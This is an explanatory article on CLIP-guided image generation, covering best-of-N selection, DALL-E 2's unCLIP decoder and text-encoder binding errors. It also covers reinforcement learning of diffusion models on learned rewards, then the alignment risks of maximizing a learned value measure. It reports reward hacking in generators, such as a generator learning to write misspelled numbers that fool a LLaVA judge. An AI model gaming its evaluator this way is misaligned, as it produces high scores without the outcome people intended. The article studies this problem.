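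By the Elo formula, a drop from 80 to 69 percent implies that a selected DALL-E picture would beat an unselected one about 64 percent of the time on matching the caption. CLIP guidance beat no guidance at a similar rate, 69 percent. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the generators differ, but in both cases CLIP improved the match to the caption and did little for realism.

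Selection is nevertheless safer in one respect, because it can only return something the generator already produces. Let A be any set of faulty pictures that CLIP overrates. If CLIP chooses among N samples, then

P(chosen picture is in A) ≤ N · P(one sample is in A)

since at least one of the N samples has to be in A before CLIP can choose it. If a generator produces a certain kind of adversarial noise once in a billion pictures, the best of 256 will contain it less than once in three million tries. A gradient search can go straight to such an image however rarely the generator would produce it.

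The bound does not protect against common faults. Suppose one picture in 50 has a word from the prompt written in it, and CLIP scores those pictures highest. The chance that at least one of 256 samples contains such a word is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99 percent, so the top-scoring sample would nearly always have writing in it. Selecting by CLIP score therefore removes the strangest failures but can make ordinary ones, such as stereotypes, more frequent.

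Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested selection on FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator than DALL-E, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. For each of 200 prompts, they generated pictures from different random noise and kept the one a chosen scorer rated highest. The budget allowed about 96 pictures per prompt. The table shows how other scorers rated the choices. The aesthetic score predicts people's ratings of visual quality, and the general grade averages five ratings out of 100 by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

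| Chosen by | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | General grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.71 | 5.79 | 84.29 |
| CLIP score | 0.82 | 5.68 | 86.15 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.69 | 6.38 | 86.04 |
| Average rank on three scorers | 0.77 | 6.06 | 88.18 |

Choosing pictures by CLIP score slightly lowered their aesthetic score, and vice versa. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking", after reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The general grade still rose in both cases. Their explanation for the small losses is similar to the one based on the bound, that selection leaves the generator unchanged, so every chosen picture is still one of its ordinary outputs. In a separate experiment with ImageNet categories, choosing by CLIP also made the collection of pictures less varied, a loss that can't be measured by scoring each picture separately.

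CLIP is poor at telling correct pictures from incorrect ones when prompts are demanding, which limits how well selection works. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts that specify numbers, colours or positions of objects. A picture counted as correct only if two automatic judges both accepted it.

| Method | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| One picture, no selection | 41.2% |
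| Best of 16, chosen by CLIP score | 47.2% |
| Best of 16, chosen by a vision-language model | 58.8% |
| Best of 16, with a perfect choice | 75.6% |

Perfect selection would have gained 34.4 percentage points, while selection with CLIP gained 6. Correct pictures were often available, but CLIP did not recognize them, which fits its weakness at binding and counting on ordinary photographs. Selection with the vision-language model, which judges whether a picture matches the prompt, achieved about half the possible gain.

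Stronger pickers have the same basic problem as CLIP. Bhatnagar had people check the pictures that the vision-language model had chosen, then tested another vision-language model as a judge. The judge accepted 34.7 percent of the chosen pictures that people called wrong, but only 18.8 percent of the wrong pictures from a fine-tuned version of the generator used without a picker. The picker had chosen each of its mistakes over 15 alternatives, so those mistakes tended to be ones that vision-language models miss. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends recording which scorers influenced training or selection and using other measures to evaluate the results. Given Bhatnagar's finding, those measures should come from a different kind of model or from people.

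## Decoding CLIP embeddings with a trained generator: DALL-E 2

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which generates a CLIP image embedding from a caption, then a picture from that embedding, instead of searching for the image with the highest CLIP score. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) call this design unCLIP in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, because its second half reverses CLIP's image encoder. That half also accepts the embedding of an existing photograph, so it can be used to see what the embedding retains.

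### From caption to embedding to picture

unCLIP adds two trained models to a CLIP whose weights stay fixed. One turns a caption into an image embedding z. Ramesh and colleagues call it the prior, but it is a separate network, unlike the generator prior that limits or pulls a search. The other model, the decoder, turns z into a picture x and can also use the caption. Together they give

p(x | caption) = p(z | caption) · p(x | z, caption)

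This is exact, because every picture has only one CLIP embedding. In the better of the two versions that the team built, generation works as follows:

1. The prior, a diffusion model for vectors instead of pixels, starts from random numbers and removes noise until it has an image embedding. It uses the caption and CLIP's text embedding of the caption.
2. It does this twice and keeps the embedding with the higher dot product with the text embedding.
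3. The decoder, a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model built like GLIDE, generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from the embedding.
4. Two further diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 and then 1,024 pixels across.

Only step 2 selects for a high CLIP score. Because it chooses between two candidates, it can at most double the probability of any particular fault.

The decoder could take the caption's text embedding directly, but the modality gap puts it outside the region the decoder has learned to handle. In tests with small models, Ramesh and colleagues found that text embeddings gave an FID of 16.55 (lower is better) with a decoder trained on image embeddings and 9.16 with one trained on text embeddings. The full design reached 7.99. The gap lowered quality, but even the first decoder produced reasonable pictures from text embeddings.

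People who compared unCLIP's pictures with GLIDE's preferred unCLIP's 48.9 percent of the time for photorealism and 45.3 percent for matching the caption, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. For variety, they preferred unCLIP's 70.5 percent of the time. Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures for a prompt converge on similar colours and camera angles. In unCLIP, the embedding fixes each picture's content before the decoder applies guidance, so pictures made from different embeddings stay varied.

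### Which ordinary images have this embedding?

Earlier methods searched for the image that scores highest for a text. The decoder is instead trained to generate ordinary images that have a given embedding. An ideal decoder would sample each image x with embedding z in proportion to p(x), its probability as an ordinary image.

Croce and colleagues made noise images whose CLIP embeddings were almost the same as those of photographs. A search for an image that matches a photograph's embedding can therefore end at noise. Using a decoder doesn't make CLIP any harder to fool, but the decoder should return something like the photograph, because it was trained only on real pictures, among which such noise almost never occurs.

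Ramesh and colleagues examined CLIP by decoding one embedding into several pictures and comparing them. When they did this with a surrealist painting, the clock and the style stayed the same while smaller details changed. They also decoded embeddings after keeping only some of the directions in which embeddings vary. With 20 directions, one decoded scene contained food and perhaps a container, and with more it contained tomatoes and a bottle. Keeping 319 of the 1,024 directions preserved nearly all the information in the embedding.

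The decoder uses what it learned in training to fill in details that the embedding doesn't specify. A detail that appears in every decoded picture may therefore come from the embedding, or it may just be common in pictures of that kind.

### The apple in the embedding

Ramesh and colleagues applied this method to the apple with a paper label reading "iPod". Their CLIP had to choose among three labels:

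| Photograph | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

From the embedding of the apple labelled "iPod", the decoder still produced apples with high probability. It never produced an iPod.

The probability of 0.02 percent looks as if the label had erased the apple, but the softmax exaggerates small differences. If CLIP multiplies cosines by 100, the gap between the two captions' cosines is

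ln(99.98 / 0.02) / 100 ≈ 8.5 / 100 = 0.085

For example, the image might have a cosine of 0.335 with the iPod caption and 0.25 with the apple caption. In other tests, 0.25 was an ordinary score for a photograph and a fitting caption. The gap of 0.085 assumes a scale of 100. Ramesh and colleagues trained a new CLIP for unCLIP and do not report its final scale, but they kept most of the original settings, which capped the scale at 100. If the scale were 50, the gap would be 0.17.

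A rough calculation shows that CLIP's answer can reverse almost completely while most of the image embedding stays the same. Suppose the apple caption led by 0.1 before the label was added, and the two captions' embeddings have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. The vector from one caption to the other then has length √(2 − 1.4) ≈ 0.77. To turn a lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.085, the image embedding has to move by at least 0.185 / 0.77 ≈ 0.24. After a move of that size, its cosine with the old embedding would still be about 0.97, compared with an average of 0.47 between unrelated photographs in an earlier CLIP. The real label probably moved the embedding further than this minimum.

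The decoded apples don't prove that this happened, because the decoder's training also affects what it draws. By Bayes' rule,

p(apple | z) / p(iPod | z) = [p(z | apple) / p(z | iPod)] · [p(apple) / p(iPod)]

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the embedding, and the second is how common the two subjects are in the training pictures. If apples were 100 times as common as iPods, the decoder would draw mostly apples even from an embedding that fitted iPods ten times better. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because apples are a tiny share of all photographs, and something must have led the decoder to draw them rather than people or dogs.

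The shape or colour of the apple may have come from the decoder's starting noise rather than the embedding. To make variations of a photograph, Ramesh and colleagues compute this noise by running the decoder's sampling process backwards on the same photograph. The noise holds the details that the embedding leaves out, and the two together are enough to reconstruct the picture. Adding fresh randomness at each sampling step makes the results vary, but it does not necessarily remove everything the starting noise carries over from the photograph.

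A better test would start from new noise and put the same "iPod" label on a mug, a shoe and a blank card. If the decoder drew mugs for the mug and shoes for the shoe, the embedding must still encode the object. If it drew apples or other fruit for the blank card, that would suggest the fruit comes from the decoder's own biases.

Azuma and Matsui's learned token recovered many labelled objects without a generator and without changing the image embeddings. The apple's embedding therefore probably still contained information about the apple, although the decoded pictures alone are weaker evidence of this than they look. Written words can also affect what such decoders produce. *Not Just Text* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that words printed on portraits shifted an unCLIP model's output toward their meaning, but it measured this shift with CLIP, which may also have given higher scores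 to images with the words painted in them.

### Swapped cubes and garbled signs

The decoder turned CLIP's embeddings into coherent pictures, but some of them didn't match the prompt. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube", unCLIP had more trouble than GLIDE giving each cube the right colour. The two decoders have nearly the same architecture, and the main difference is that unCLIP's also receives a CLIP embedding.

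Similar errors appeared when Ramesh and colleagues encoded existing images and decoded them again. In two examples, two objects swapped colours, and in a third, the decoder did not reliably reproduce which object was bigger. These reconstructions use neither CLIP's text encoder nor unCLIP's prior, so the information was lost in the image embedding or in the decoder.

Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the decoder swaps objects' colours because of the CLIP embedding, which they say does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. The bag-of-words tests fit this explanation, but Koishigarina and colleagues used probes that could read each object's attribute from CLIP's image embeddings. If unCLIP's version of CLIP is similar, the embedding contains the binding and the decoder fails to use it. This may be because the binding is seldom needed to reconstruct web pictures, where lemons are nearly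 always yellow and grass is green. Running the probes on unCLIP's own CLIP, with images whose colours the decoder swaps, would help locate the problem. If the probes matched the colours to the right objects, the decoder would be at fault.

The decoder could also have used the caption to get the cubes right. Ramesh and colleagues kept GLIDE's separate text pathway because they hoped it would learn aspects of language that CLIP misses, such as binding, but they found that it helped little. During training, they removed the caption half of the time but the CLIP embedding only 10 percent of the time. The embedding also conveys most of what a caption mentions, so the decoder would have gained little from learning the rest from word order. GLIDE, which had no CLIP embedding to rely on, did better with the same kind of pathway.

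unCLIP also had trouble writing the words that a prompt asked for. Given "A sign that says deep learning", it drew signs with garbled letters. VQGAN+CLIP had a different problem with text, since it often added words that nobody wanted. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the embedding may not record spelling precisely. They add that the model receives captions in chunks of several letters, which hides the spelling, so it has to learn from pictures how each chunk looks in writing.

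Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP could match most images of random letter strings to the right text among 20,000. This does not contradict the first explanation, because an embedding can hold enough information to pick a string from a list but too little to spell it. Picking one of 20,000 strings takes about 14 bits, while writing an arbitrary six-letter string takes about 28, since there are 26⁶, or roughly 309 million, of them.

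unCLIP also produced too little detail in complex scenes such as Times Square. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which composes every picture at 64 by 64 pixels before the other models enlarge it.

### Adding to CLIP's text encoder and replacing it

Most later generators did not predict an image embedding and instead directly used the output of a text encoder, at first often CLIP's. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine it with T5, a language model trained only on text. *oboro* describes CLIP as supplying the concepts and style, and T5 as supplying the syntax, spatial relations and spelling.

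*GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that newer generators increasingly replace or supplement CLIP and T5 with large language models, including ones that also process images. FLUX.2, for example, uses language models such as Qwen. *i1* (2026) compared several encoders within one generator design and got the best results from T5Gemma, a descendant of T5, which beat both a recent CLIP-style encoder and ordinary language models.

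Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, found that the image generator, not just a better text encoder, solves much of the binding problem. They replaced each word's vector with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. Each average contains information about the word's meaning and position, but not about the other words in the prompt. The vectors for "a white box on a black box" therefore contain no direct information about which box is white.

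Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still handled such prompts well. For most combinations of generator and test set, a vision-language model judged the pictures no worse than those from the full text encoding at least 65 percent of the time. It judged the full-encoding pictures no worse 70 to 90 percent of the time, so the averages did lose something. Two older generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.2 percent) and SDXL (4 percent), failed almost completely.

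The newer generators are transformers, which can relate every word to every part of the picture, while the older ones use a design called a U-Net. To check that this difference matters, Spingarn and colleagues paired both designs with the same T5 encoder and tested them on artificial scenes. The transformer's pictures were no worse in 67.6 percent of cases and the U-Net's in 26.3 percent. A transformer that receives the words in order can itself determine which colour belongs to which box. unCLIP's decoder also received a caption but relied mainly on a single vector for the whole picture.

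Prompts that ask for written text were an exception. Without information about context, the three newer models matched the full encoding only 24 to 37 percent of the time. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to quotation marks, which change a word's vector and make the generator write the word instead of drawing what it names.

### Binding and spelling in 2026

The best current generators would rarely fail on a prompt with two cubes. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model answer a checklist of questions about each picture. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests spelling with prompts that specify 944 characters on average, spread over four to twelve places in the picture. Another vision-language model rates how correct and complete the text is. The table shows the results for models in both tests.

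| Model | Questions passed on binding prompts | Fidelity of long texts, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 97% | 99.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 97% | 95.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 93% | 27.9 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 90% | 59.3 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 89% | 33.3 |

A model that is good at binding can still spell badly. FLUX.1 dev, which adds T5 to CLIP, still scored only 0.9 on long texts. The scores are a judge's ratings, not percentages of correct letters, and the judge made mistakes, such as giving full marks to a picture with degraded small characters. In April 2026, the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* called text rendering the weakest dimension for nearly all the models it covered.

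HiDream-O1-Image has no separate text encoder and generates pixels directly in one network. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) attributes the model's accurate lettering to this design. On a test with two to five short texts per picture, the model got 91.3 percent of words right, compared with 90.0 percent for GPT Image 2. It scored much lower on long texts, which suggests that removing the separate encoder is not enough to make lettering accurate.

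Human ratings differ more between models than scores on the binding checklist do. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated from 1 to 10 how well pictures matched their prompts. GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96, while GLM-Image averaged only 2.69, although it had passed 87 percent of the checklist questions on binding. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but a picture can also satisfy most items on a checklist and still get an important one wrong.

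Even the strongest models fail when a prompt has many parts or contradicts what is usual. Liang and colleagues asked for five mariachi musicians with specified instruments, and GPT Image 2 and Seedream 4.5 mixed up or left out some of them. When asked for a white tennis ball, GPT Image 2 drew the usual yellow-green one. *GenOlympiad* (2026) collects much harder prompts, including counterfactual ones. On its strict score, Nano Banana Pro reached 23.9 and GPT-Image-2.5 reached 14.9. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts, so part of the difficulty is working out what the picture should contain.

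These generators improved at binding attributes to objects because they receive the words in a form that preserves their order. CLIP's score has not improved in this respect. Liang and colleagues report that the score is still high when two subjects in a picture have swapped colours.

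## Training generators on CLIP-based and other learned rewards

Many of the newest generators no longer contain CLIP, but models made from CLIP still help to train them. A developer produces pictures with an already trained generator, scores them with a learned model (the reward), and changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring pictures become more probable. In most CLIP-guided synthesis, the generator stayed fixed, and its prior kept the search near ordinary pictures. Training on a reward changes the prior, so it can become less effective at keeping the results near ordinary pictures.

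### When the generator's weights change

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method works as follows:

1. The generator makes 256 pictures from a set of prompts, and the program records every denoising step.
2. The reward model scores the finished pictures, and the program compares each score with the usual score for the same prompt.
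3. The program changes the weights so that steps leading to above-average pictures become more probable and steps leading to the others less probable.
4. The changed generator makes the next 256 pictures.

The program doesn't use the reward's gradient, so any function that returns a number can serve as the reward. Training also raised the score more than guidance during sampling did. Scored by a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture, 50 pictures of a wolf averaged 5.95 without optimization, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after training.

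An older method that Black and colleagues compare with theirs makes it easier to see what happens to the prior. It trains the generator on its own pictures and gives each picture a weight of exp(β · reward), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. If every round worked perfectly, the probability of a picture x after k rounds would be

pₖ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(kβ · reward(x))

where p₀ is the original generator. Choosing the best of 256 finished pictures can make a rare fault at most 256 times as common, but repeated training has no such limit. Suppose a kind of faulty picture starts at one in a billion and its odds grow 2.7-fold in every round. After 21 rounds, it makes up more than half of the output. A real generator would never produce that picture in the first rounds, so it would have to get there by way of less extreme ones, such as marks that look a little like letters before actual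 letters.

Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for making pictures that were hard to compress. The generator first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually it produced only noise. Noise is hard to compress, so the reward was accurate, but the generator had lost the tendency to make recognizable pictures, which it had learned from a huge collection of images.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty, with weight λ, that grows as the trained generator departs from the original. The ideal result is then

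p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(reward(x) / λ)

and its most probable picture is the one that maximizes reward(x) + λ · log p₀(x). This is the general problem of CLIP-guided synthesis again, with the original generator supplying the measure of realism. A large λ preserves the prior but allows little improvement. Black and colleagues used no penalty and picked by eye the last version of each model before its pictures deteriorated. They cite work on language models suggesting that such penalties may do no more than stopping early would.

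Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the pictures do not get better. The developers of DRaFT, a method that trains a generator with the reward's gradient, took it as a sign of a deficient reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximizing the expected reward makes reward hacking unavoidable, but it uses the term to mean a loss of variety. Even with a perfect reward, an unrestricted generator would repeat its highest-scoring picture for each prompt, though that picture would be good. Errors in the reward help explain why pictures also become distorted.

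### Rewards built on CLIP

The simplest CLIP-based reward is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses it as one of five rewards.

Other rewards start from CLIP and add human judgements. The aesthetic predictor that Black and colleagues used is a linear function of CLIP's image embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. It does not take the prompt as input. The highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks, and training Stable Diffusion on this predictor turned natural-looking animals into artistic drawings. The predictor reflected a real preference of its raters, but they had not been asked whether a prompt for a wolf should produce a photograph or a painting.

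Preference models learn from choices between pictures made for the same prompt. For the first Human Preference Score, or HPS, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where people used Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, usually received four pictures, and sent one back to have it refined. The team trained CLIP further so that the prompt's embedding moved closer to the chosen picture's and away from those of the rejected ones. HPS is the resulting cosine multiplied by 100. They then tested how often different judges could pick out the user's choice among 5,000 new cases:

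| Judge | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 26.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 31.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, the version they tuned) | 32.9% |
| People in the study | 42.0% |
| CLIP after tuning | 43.5% |

The tuned version was 17.4 points better than chance, compared with only 6.8 for CLIP. The tuned model also did slightly better than people, but this doesn't make it a better judge of pictures, because people's tastes differ and the model had learned from thousands of choices in the same channel. Wu and colleagues also found that HPS gives less weight than CLIP to whether a picture matches its prompt.

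Moderate use of HPS produced pictures that people preferred. Wu and colleagues used it to sort existing generated pictures into good and bad, added the words "Weird image." to the captions of the bad ones, and trained Stable Diffusion on both, along with about 200,000 real images. They then used "Weird image." as a negative prompt when generating pictures. For 72 of 100 prompts, most of the five people who compared the results preferred the new model's picture, and misshapen limbs became less common. The real images and the fixed set of training pictures probably helped keep the generator close to its original prior.

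Such a reward can be less reliable in reinforcement learning. HPS still compares one image vector with one text vector, as CLIP does, and it was trained only on people's choices between pictures that Stable Diffusion already produced. As training changes a generator, it can start making pictures unlike any that people judged.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues also tried a reward that used the vision-language model LLaVA instead of a CLIP score. They asked LLaVA what was happening in each picture. The reward was how much of the prompt's meaning LLaVA's description contained, as measured by a language model.

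This worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator had never succeeded with that prompt, so training on it alone would probably have achieved nothing. Results improved because the generator was trained on prompts with easier animals at the same time. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not explicitly favor that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing such things are usually drawn as cartoons, or that LLaVA recognizes them more easily in that style.

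When prompts named a number of animals, the generator wrote text loosely resembling the number, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. LLaVA treated even misspelled text as evidence of the count, so the generator had learned a typographic attack through training. Black and colleagues give this as an example and do not report how often it happened.

The turtle case is good evidence that a trained generator can exploit a judge that reads text in images, but it does not show which part of the judge caused the error. CLIP could be the source, since the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested for their reading errors all used one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. But those were later models, so they do not establish which encoder the turtle judge used. Even if it was CLIP, the language model could have contributed, since LLaVA models with the same encoder differed widely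 in how often misleading labels led to wrong answers.

### Faults particular to each reward and a fault they share

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards by training the generator Janus-Pro separately on each: HPS, Grounding DINO (a detector that finds objects named in a text), ORM (a multimodal language model tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt), and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

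Each reward changed the images in a recognizable way. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects, and this model's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with centred objects, which are easy to check but less varied and less realistic. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO moderated the changes, but the colours were still too strong.

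Under all four rewards, the pictures also contained structural errors, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent these errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one picture as having such errors and the other as error-free. HPS scored the error-free picture higher in 53 percent of pairs, barely above chance, and an aesthetic predictor built on CLIP did so in only 42 percent. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149.

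CLIP is therefore not the only reward model with this fault. A detector can find a tennis racket even if it is bent, and nothing requires it to lower the score for the bend. Training may not have created many of these errors. Hong and colleagues' measure of artifacts did not improve meaningfully during training, which is consistent with a generator that already made such mistakes and received no reward for correcting them.

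Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an additional reward equal to the probability that another vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. A program improved the wording of the question using about 200 example images. The final version gave the picture without artifacts the higher reward in 80 percent of pairs. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, of pictures from the larger Janus-Pro model. Where there are two numbers, the second is the rating after adding ArtifactReward.

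| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.47, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.63 | 0.54, 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.64 | 0.60, 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.59 |

Realism improved in every case, most for HPS, where the plain reward had reduced it. Adding the new reward usually lowered aesthetic quality somewhat, partly because the colours became less intense. No people rated these pictures, and ArtifactReward and GPT-4o may overlook some of the same errors because both are models that answer questions about images.

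Another remedy is to make the existing reward harder to exploit. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training with the gradient of HPS v2.1, a later version of HPS, raised that score while other scores and the visible quality of the pictures fell. Flattening the reward, so that small changes to the picture or to the reward model's weights affect it less, reduced this problem. Random augmentation had helped CLIP-guided search for much the same reason.

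### Stronger generators have more to lose

On the smaller Janus-Pro model, HPS raised all three of GPT-4o's ratings, including realism (from 0.36 to 0.45). On the larger model, it lowered realism and the match with the prompt. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, found a similar difference with a reward that combined the CLIP score and HPS v2.1. They trained two generators with an existing method, DanceGRPO, and tested them on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check which objects are in a picture and their number, colours and positions.

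| Generator | GenEval before | GenEval after | Counting before | Counting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (0.9 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| FLUX.1 dev (12 billion) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The older generator improved, mostly because it now showed both objects when a prompt named two. FLUX.1 got worse at counting and at colours, and its pictures had exaggerated contrast and a pixelated, overstylized look. A crude reward can detect many of a weak generator's errors, but a strong generator makes fewer errors of that kind, so more of the remaining differences in score are likely to come from errors in the reward. But two pairs of models are not much evidence for a general rule, and Sun and colleagues tested DanceGRPO against their own method, using different prompts from those DanceGRPO's developers had used.

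Their explanation is based on the narrow range of CLIP scores. DanceGRPO generates a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 then become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 become the same four values, so the generator learns as much from the second group as from the first, even though differences of a thousandth may be only noise.

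Sun and colleagues stopped dividing reward differences by each group's spread and gave large differences extra weight. FLUX.1 then scored 0.67 on GenEval, slightly above its original score, and its pictures had fewer of the visible faults. The model's counting score was 0.64, still well below the original 0.74. Training FLUX.1 with DanceGRPO raised its HPS score but hardly raised its CLIP score, so pursuing a higher CLIP score can't alone explain the damage.

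### Several rewards at once

Training on several rewards can raise all of them. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a mixture of rewards and improved its result on every benchmark they tested. But pictures can get worse in ways that such scores don't measure. *GDRO* (2026) shows pictures from another method, Flow-GRPO, after training on GenEval alone. Most had become flat drawings on plain backgrounds, with objects out of proportion. Training for legible text made the letters large and bold, and other things the prompt had asked for disappeared.

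Some side effects of training on a reward remain when a generator learns from several specialists, each trained on a different reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StepX-OPD*, studied generators that had learned from three specialists, one trained on GenEval, one on legible text and one on PickScore, a preference model built on CLIP. DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD are two ways of combining the specialists. The researchers generated three pictures for each of 1,633 prompts that gave no reason to include text, then ran text-recognition software on the pictures.

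| Generator | Pictures with any text | Pictures repeating part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, original | 166 | 21 |
| The same, after Flow-OPD | 238 | 66 |
| The same, after DiffusionOPD | 699 | 218 |
| FLUX.1 dev, original | 177 | 8 |
| The same, after Flow-OPD | 276 | 54 |
| The same, after DiffusionOPD | 266 | 44 |

After training with DiffusionOPD, Stable Diffusion wrote part of the prompt into 4.4 percent of its pictures, up from 0.4 percent. The reward for legible text is a likely cause, since it encouraged the generator to write. The average PickScore for these prompts still rose from 0.838 to 0.912. This does not establish that PickScore favoured the words, but someone tracking only the average would not have noticed them.

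How often the generators wrote the prompt into the picture depended strongly on its wording. Wang and colleagues tested faster versions that need only four sampling steps, using 100 prompts phrased like slogans or titles and 100 plain descriptions of scenes with nothing to write on. For the slogans and titles, the original generator repeated the prompt in 16.8 percent of pictures, and the generator trained with DiffusionOPD did so in 78.2 percent. Neither did so for the plain descriptions, whereas VQGAN+CLIP had painted letters even for a word like "peas". The training seems to have made the generator too likely to print a phrase. Wang and colleagues' own training method, which used the same specialists, reduced the 218 pictures to 94, and a refined version reduced them to 84, still four times as many as the original generator produced.

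## What these failures imply about maximizing a learned concept

CLIP-guided search and training on a reward have the same structure. In both, a model learns from examples to score something, and a second process searches for whatever scores highest. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, worry about this structure when the score is meant to represent human values. A future system might learn what people value from examples, much as CLIP learned "a photo of a dog", and then search for the plan that scores highest. That plan could bring about something worthless that the system's model of values rates as excellent, much as CLIP gives a high score to a white canvas with a few specks.

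The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrate the general danger with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then lost his food, his water and his daughter. Midas misstated his preferences, but a learned concept can fail even if every example it was learned from was correct.

### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

Write V(x) for how good an outcome x really is and L(x) for the score a system has learned. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for any possible outcome. If x′ has the highest learned score and x* is truly best, then

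V(x′) ≥ L(x′) − ε ≥ L(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε

The system loses at most 2ε, no matter how hard it searches. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that if you add a second goal to a correct measure of value, maximizing the sum still gives a good world as long as the second goal can contribute only a little. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, and that the fragile part is defining them.

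But testing a model on examples shows only that errors are rare or small among similar outcomes, which doesn't establish such a bound. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on robustness and alignment, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the axes ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres that the test had missed.

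A maximizer is much more likely than a random test to find worthless outcomes that a learned concept scores highly. If one outcome in a billion is worthless but has the top score, a test on a million random outcomes has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such an outcome. A search that always reaches the top score will always find one. CLIP makes this kind of error, because it scores ordinary photographs sensibly but scores some noise even higher.

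### What a future might lack

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a slightly wrong measure of value would often lead to a much worse future, which would make these errors more serious. His thesis is that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky supports this by imagining minds that each lack one human value. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be this bad,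 not that all of them would be.

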